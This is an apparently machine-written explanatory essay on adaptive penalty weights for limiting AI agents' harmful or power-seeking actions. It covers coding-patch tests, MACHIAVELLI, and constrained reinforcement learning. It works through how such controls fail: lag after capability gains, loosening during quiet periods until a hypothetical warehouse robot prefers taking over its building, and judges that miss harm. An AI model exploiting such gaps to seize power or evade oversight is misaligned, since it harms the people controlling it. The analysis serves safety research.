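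They also varied the default, with a target of 10%. Always using the patch that took the least effort gave a rate of 10.4%, the patch with the lowest penalty gave 11.1%, the patch with the best worst score gave 9.8%, and the patch with the highest average score gave 10.7%. The last three defaults depend on the evaluators' judgments, so they could occasionally be harmful patches. The rates still stayed within 1.1 points of the target, which is reassuring.

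In the main version of the test, ten copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 scored patches by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Targets of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% gave rates of 1.3%, 5.0%, 9.7% and 17.0%, compared with 55% without a penalty. But at the 5% target, only 14.3% of the chosen patches solved their task, compared with 29% without a penalty and 12% when the agent always used the default.

In one further run, the share of tasks with a harmful candidate jumped from 20% to 80% after 100 tasks and returned to 20% after another 100. With a target of 5%, the rates in the three phases were 6.7%, 6.1% and 3.8%. An alternative method, in which evaluators voted and an algorithm adjusted the passing score, let through 18.2% in the middle phase. Adapting to this change is still easier than adapting to a gain in capability, because harmful patches became more common but not necessarily harder to stop.

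The rule also came close to its targets in MACHIAVELLI, the collection of text games. The loss counted ethical violations, such as deception and theft, beyond those in the mildest available option, but not the benchmark's power scores. In one game, targets of 5%, 10% and 15% gave violation rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%, compared with 21.5% without a penalty. In another, the rates were 6.1%, 8.2% and 12.0%, compared with 30%. At the 15% target, the agent lost no reward in the first game and about a fifth of its reward in the second.

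The figures for the strictest target may look better than they should. A single action can involve several violations, so Overman and Bayati's loss can exceed 1, which the bound doesn't allow. In the first game at the 5% target, λ started at 0 and its peak averaged 0.82. With η at 0.1, reaching that peak takes total losses of at least 8.2 within 100 steps, but the reported rate of 6.2% corresponds to only about six violations. The percentages probably count steps with at least one violation, however many each involved.

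### Fixed and adjustable weights in a changing world

Overman and Bayati built a grid world with seasons to compare the rule with a fixed λ. The agent has to reach a goal, and a step counts as harmful if it lands on a cell with animals. Animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter, and a full cycle takes 50 steps. The evaluators are Q-values for eight auxiliary goals, one per species, so the setup is close to the original form of attainable utility preservation.

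An agent with λ fixed at 0.2 caused harm on 22.5% of steps, and an agent with an adjustable λ and a target of 22.5% did so on 22.9%. The second agent collected more reward, 70 against 62. Its harm rate also varied less across five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points instead of 1.3. Because the two harm rates were nearly equal, the extra reward must have come from taking risks at better times.

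A closer look at 70 steps from each season gives a more mixed picture:

| | Summer, fixed λ | Summer, adjustable λ | Winter, fixed λ | Winter, adjustable λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals harmed | 88 | 61 | 19 | 55 |
| Longest wait, in steps | 24 | 14 | 33 | 12 |
| Cells visited | 34 | 24 | 19 | 36 |

Across both seasons, the agent with the adjustable λ harmed 116 animals and the other harmed 107. The rule held the number of harmful steps to its target, but the loss was 1 whether a step harmed one animal or ten. Overman and Bayati consider the extra winter harm a reasonable exchange for more exploration. The world changed in this experiment but the agent did not become more capable, so the comparison provides little evidence about drift.

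### How long can λ lag behind a gain in capability?

The smallest safe penalty weight, λ, is at most the largest utility advantage of any action over the default, divided by the smallest penalty on any harmful action. Suppose these are 1 and 0.2, so a λ of 5 is enough. If the agent then learns new harmful actions that look more like the default to the evaluators, and the smallest penalty falls to 0.1, ruling out every harmful action takes a λ of 10. Evaluator errors can have the same effect, since errors totaling 0.05 across all evaluators can lower a penalty by 0.1.

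If λ was at 5 when this happened, it has to rise by 5. Each harmful step adds 0.095, so the agent could take 53 harmful steps in a row (5 / 0.095 ≈ 52.6) before λ was high enough. Overman and Bayati construct a worst case of this kind and use it to prove that a delay of roughly this length is unavoidable for their rule.

The total number of harmful steps can be higher if they are spread out, because λ falls between them. If the agent causes harm on one step in ten, each group of ten steps raises λ by only 0.05, so raising λ by 5 takes 100 harmful steps over 1,000 steps. If it causes harm on one step in twenty, λ has no net increase, because the harm rate equals the rate the designers said they would tolerate.

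A bigger step size shortens the delay. With η at 1, six harmful steps in a row would be enough. But a single harmful step would then raise λ by 0.95, and the agent might do nothing useful for up to 19 steps while λ came back down.

The right η also depends on the units of the penalty. If the evaluators' scores were ten times smaller, λ would have to rise by 50 instead of 5, and the agent could take 527 harmful steps instead of 53. Designers no longer have to match λ to the scale of the penalty, but without a reference quantity they have to match η to it instead.

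If the agent keeps improving, so that the λ it needs rises by r at every step, the average loss settles at α + r/η, provided the rule keeps up. With r at 0.01, the loss is 15%, three times the target, for as long as the improvement continues. Even when every step is harmful, the rule raises λ by only 0.095 per step, so λ falls behind if the needed value rises faster than that.

### What happens when nothing goes wrong?

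With the same settings, 200 steps without recorded harm lower the penalty weight λ by 1. An agent could use those steps to gather passwords, money or computing time, and as long as nobody recorded any harm, the penalty on each further gain would shrink.

The improved warehouse robot's ordinary plan of fetching boxes has a utility of 0.5 and an impact of 1, while taking over the building has a utility of 0.9 and an impact of 10. Suppose λ starts at 0.4, the robot chooses one plan a day, and the rule lowers λ by 0.005 after each day without a loss. After 72 days of fetching boxes, λ is 0.04, so the takeover scores 0.5 and fetching boxes scores 0.46. The robot would then choose the takeover, which would be the first loss the rule could respond to.

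When designers loosen the allowance by hand, they can stop as soon as the robot is useful. The rule keeps lowering λ until losses reach the tolerated rate, even if the robot is already useful, because it treats a period without losses as a sign that the agent is too cautious.

The general version of the rule allows λ to fall below zero. If λ starts at 0.5, 200 quiet steps take it to −0.5, and an action with a penalty of 2 then gains 1 in score. The agent would earn a bonus for departing from the default. In the coding test, Overman and Bayati kept λ at zero or above, and a power penalty would need the same floor.

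Setting α to zero would stop the loosening, because λ could then only rise. With a safe weight of 5, a starting λ of 0 and η at 0.1, the losses would add up to at most 51 over the agent's lifetime. But a false alarm would tighten the penalty permanently. The same thing happens if the agent always uses the smallest past value of the impact unit and one of those values is far too small.

Overman and Bayati acknowledge that rare catastrophes are a limitation of their rule, which controls a long-run rate, and they suggest combining it with monitoring of individual actions. One catastrophe in 1,000 steps is a rate of 0.1%, far below a 5% target. The rule would raise λ by 0.095 after the catastrophe, and 19 steps without another catastrophe would undo that increase.

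Other researchers have changed what the rule controls. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) weights violations by severity, which limits their average severity as well as their frequency. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) controls the average loss over the worst outcomes instead of over all outcomes. Both methods still learn from past losses, so neither would help with a catastrophe that nobody survives.

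Overman and Bayati also note that reliable losses may arrive rarely, or that losses may come from a judge that makes mistakes. They prove that random errors matter less over time, and that a delay of up to D steps adds only D/T to the bound. Systematic errors don't fade, so if a judge misses half of all harmful steps, a 5% target allows a true rate of 10%. A more capable agent might cause harm that the judge no longer recognizes, and λ would then fall as the agent became more dangerous.

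### Can designers set a limit that keeps its meaning?

Constrained reinforcement learning has used adjustable weights for years. Designers specify a reward, a separate cost and a limit on the average cost. The agent maximizes the reward minus a multiplier times the cost. The multiplier rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. This is the same update, with the average cost in place of the loss and the limit in place of α.

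The standard automatic update to the penalty weight also lags. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) describe it as integral control, which responds to the running total of past errors. It overshoots and oscillates, so they made the weight respond to the current violation and its trend as well. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that this version was still sensitive to its settings. They added a running estimate of other disturbances to the cost, and cut the rate of violations by up to 74% in benchmark tests.

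*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets the multiplier rise before the average cost reaches the limit. The method gives extra weight to the attempts with the highest reward after the penalty, so the multiplier rises early if those attempts are also costly. This would help with an agent whose highest-scoring plans are becoming dangerous, provided that the cost measure captures the danger.

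Designers could make the cost a measure of the agent's gain in power, so that the multiplier could rise without anyone being harmed. But the multiplier would then enforce a limit that may stop matching the designers' intent as the agent becomes more capable. Suppose the cost is the gain divided by a re-measured reference, and the limit is 0.02 per step. An agent whose power grows by 1% per step never reaches the limit, so the multiplier stays at zero however powerful the agent becomes. Without the division, a limit that once allowed an action could forbid it after the agent learned to work ten times as fast.

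A good limit could make it unnecessary to adjust the weight. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) keeps the weight fixed and penalizes only the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the weight is 20, exceeding the limit by more than 0.05 brings a penalty greater than 1, which is more than any behaviour can earn. This remains true however many new plans the agent discovers, as long as it still has one that meets the limit. But because the limit applies to the average cost, the agent could still take a rare and very costly action without exceeding it.

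Learned cost scores are poor units for setting a limit. Pandit and colleagues show that a cost model trained by comparing answers can rate a safe answer as unsafe because the answer was paired with safer ones in training. They train their own model on answers labeled safe or unsafe. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), the limit on a learned cost was −4 for one language model and 0.8 for another, because the first already had a low cost before the method was applied. Setting the limit according to each model's starting cost is a form of rebaselining.

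Using the same number for every task also has problems. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports a test with a cost limit of 20 on six simulated robot tasks. On two of them, every method's reward fell to nearly zero.

The percentages in the coding test look like more stable units if the scorer is accurate, since 5% of patches means the same thing whoever writes them. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) trained a model to answer questions about images, with limits of 10% on harmful help and 10% on needless refusals. The scorer overestimated refusals by 16 points, so the rule in effect enforced a limit of −6%, which no model can meet. The multiplier for refusals kept climbing even though a separate judge found that only about 2% of answers to harmless requests were refusals. If a scorer instead underestimates the rate, the multiplier can stay at zero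 while the true rate is above the limit.

Han corrected the scores with a set of labelled answers, and harmful help on new prompts fell to 4.8%, compared with 7.6% for uncorrected limits and 8.9% for ordinary training. The error in the refusal scores stayed about the same throughout training, but the error in the harm scores changed as the model did, so Han took the labelled answers from many stages of training instead of only the start. An agent that kept learning after deployment would need new labels from time to time.

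Han also found that scaling rewards can make a multiplier completely ineffective. A common training method divides the rewards for each group of answers by their spread. For harmful requests, raising the multiplier increases the spread by the same factor, so the division cancels the increase. The multiplier climbed above 3, but the rate of harmful help was 10.2%, no better than with ordinary training.

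Limits on things people can count outside the agent, such as money spent, accounts opened or machines it controls, would avoid most of these problems. Their units don't change when the agent revises its estimates, and applying them doesn't require a learned scorer. They would also apply to the warehouse robot as soon as it started using its password to control the other robots, but they would not detect the discovery itself, or an ability that nobody had thought to count.
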